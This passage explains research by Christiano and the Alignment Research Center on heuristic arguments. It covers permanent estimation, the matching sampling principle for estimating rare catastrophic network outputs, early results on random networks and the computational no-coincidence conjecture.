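Regression can combine these estimates, but the result can be impossible. If the entries come from a standard normal distribution, the combined estimate for a 2 × 2 table is the row estimate plus the column estimate, minus the estimate from the overall total, plus 1/2. For rows (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), this gives 0.31 + 0.31 − 1.36 + 0.5 = −0.24. A table of positive numbers can't have a negative permanent, and the actual permanent of this one is 0.31.

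A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the estimate from the total. Here it gives 0.07, which is too low but at least positive. However, it doesn't satisfy the accuracy conditions, because they concern the effect of adding a correction, not multiplying by one. Christiano and colleagues knew of no principled way to repair the regression estimate. They concluded that accuracy over a distribution was unlikely to be the right formal version of their principle, and left open which version is right.

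The example of the permanent is a stronger objection to accuracy as a standard of good reasoning than the example of normal variables, where the accurate estimate can take too long to find. Regression easily finds an accurate estimate of the permanent, but someone who knows that every entry of the matrix is positive would reject that estimate.

### The network as the mathematical object

Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in using heuristic arguments to reason about neural networks, rather than using networks to judge mathematical statements, as in the debate about training. Once training ends, the weights determine the network's average output over all possible inputs, but there are far too many inputs to calculate the average directly. Someone who knows every weight can therefore still be logically uncertain about what the network will do.

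The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which describes the group's work during 2025, applies this to rare catastrophes. Suppose another program labels each of a network's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Developers want to know how often random inputs produce catastrophic outputs, so that they can train the network to produce fewer of them. They could run the network on many random inputs, but if catastrophic outputs are very rare, they may never see one.

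An explanation of the network's structure could make it easier to estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating this by sampling random inputs would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

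An algorithm, not a person, would read the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand. This only partly achieves what Taylor wanted, because people would understand the rules for using explanations but not necessarily the explanation of any particular network.

### The matching sampling principle

The standard of comparison is random sampling. If developers average a network's output over m random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by m. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator can always do at least as well by using an explanation. For each network design, there should be an estimator such that every choice of weights has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the list of weights, with which the estimator does the following for every m:

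1. It takes no more than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network m times.
2. Its squared error is no larger than the expected squared error from m random inputs.
3. It works "mechanistically", by deducing the answer from the network's structure.

As it stands, a useless explanation can satisfy the first two conditions. It can just contain the network's average output, which the estimator copies.

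To prevent this, the Alignment Research Center divides the network's input into a context and a remainder. Someone writes the explanation, then draws a context at random, and the estimator has to estimate the network's average output for that context over all possible remainders. Its squared error, averaged over contexts, must match that of sampling. If the context has 100 bits, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible contexts, too many for a short explanation to list an answer for each, so it has to describe something that helps with most of them.

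The principle can't require a good answer for every context. A context might be the code of a complicated program, which the network runs on the rest of the input. The explanation can't describe that program's structure, because whoever wrote the explanation didn't know which program the context would contain.

For example, suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple argument gives an estimate of 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 random samples. But if an explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. If it has time to check only 512, it does only slightly better than sampling, so the principle is meant only to match sampling. The group expects larger gains for trained networks because they have more structure.

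Developers also need a way to find the explanation. In a stronger version of the principle, a second algorithm monitors the network's training and builds the explanation as training proceeds, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If this doubled the computation needed for training, the group would consider it well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

### What "mechanistic" leaves undefined

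The first two conditions are precise, but the Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Without the mechanistic condition, the principle would be trivial, because an estimator could run the network on random inputs.

Suppose a simple argument predicts that a network's average output is 0, but an estimator tries 100 of the network's 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate near 1. A mechanistic estimator should instead return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no explanation that connects those inputs to the rest. It ignores strong evidence by design, because the group wants it to find the reason for the network's behaviour, and sampling can show only that a reason probably exists.

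Whether the estimator avoids random sampling is only a rough test, because a program could choose its test inputs by a fixed but complicated rule. Its results would be just as accurate and just as uninformative as those from random inputs.

### Results for small networks

The group reported progress on three problems, none of which it had yet published:

| Problem | Reported result |
|---|---|
| The chance that a random direction lies on the required side of every one of a set of random planes | An algorithm that competes with sampling in theory and in practice |
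| The average output of a very wide network with random weights | Successful tests and a sketch of a proof |
| The average output of a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training sets only the final weights | Substantial progress, but no complete solution |

The method for random planes also works for some random logical formulas and for the permanents of matrices whose entries are randomly 1 or −1.

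For random networks, the algorithm starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and estimates those of each layer in turn. With more time, it can also track how three or more units vary together. This is a version of the elaborate method that the 2022 paper found inadequate for circuits. It does better here because the correlations it leaves out are usually small in a wide network with random weights.

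Training removes that assurance because the final weights can be chosen so that the most important relationships involve many units at once, and dropping those relationships may ruin the estimate. For the partly trained network, the group instead includes the necessary information about the weights in the explanation. It was still looking for a fast enough way to add up the resulting terms. Even a full solution would cover only a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, which is very far from a language model. The group expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder than the random networks it has studied.

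### Whether every coincidence has an explanation

The matching sampling principle assumes that a network's unusual behaviour always has an explanation of reasonable length. In 2023, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the more general idea that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Christiano and colleagues cite this idea as an important motivation.

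In 2025, the Alignment Research Center proposed a precise version for computation, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. Most such circuits have at least one input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. There are 2<sup>2n</sup> inputs with this ending, and if the outputs look random, each output has a 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of having it too. The expected number of such inputs is therefore about 2<sup>n</sup>, or 1,024 for n = 10, in which case the chance of finding none is about e<sup>−1,024</sup>.

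A circuit with no examples would therefore be an extreme coincidence unless its structure explained why it had none. According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checker that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with no examples, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept some circuits that do have examples. This matters because most computer scientists believe that some claims of this kind have no short proof. Refuting the conjecture would be very difficult, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. If P = NP, a checker could efficiently determine whether a circuit has any examples without an explanation, so the conjecture would be true.

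The conjecture guarantees only that a good explanation exists. It doesn't provide a way to find one or to turn a partial explanation into a probability.

### The missing estimator

The main objection to this programme is that nobody has produced a satisfactory general estimator. The 2022 paper found none that met its six rules, and the 2024 paper rejected its most concrete proposal for a further rule. Mathematicians can already tell that the twin-prime argument is good and that the same argument about consecutive primes is bad. The theory describes this skill but doesn't explain it, because it doesn't yet have exact rules for separating good arguments from bad ones.

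Christiano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and proposed testing any candidate estimator on a large private collection of arguments whose conclusions experts would be very surprised to see overturned. A good estimator should reach the same conclusions and stick to them when someone adds misleading arguments. This test can reveal failures, but it still relies on experts' intuitions to decide which arguments are good.

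*Competing with sampling* replies that the Alignment Research Center now has a better benchmark. The center previously had no particular standard for when a method was good enough, but it can now compare a method's speed and error with those of random sampling, by experiment or by proof, without judging whether the arguments seem convincing. The center also points out that an estimator that worked for every program with a fixed time limit would solve the problem for every network design.

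This answers the complaint that progress was impossible to measure, but only for questions about averages. For example, someone can estimate the number of twin primes below a million by testing random numbers in that range and seeing what share start a pair, but no sample of numbers would settle whether there are infinitely many twin primes.
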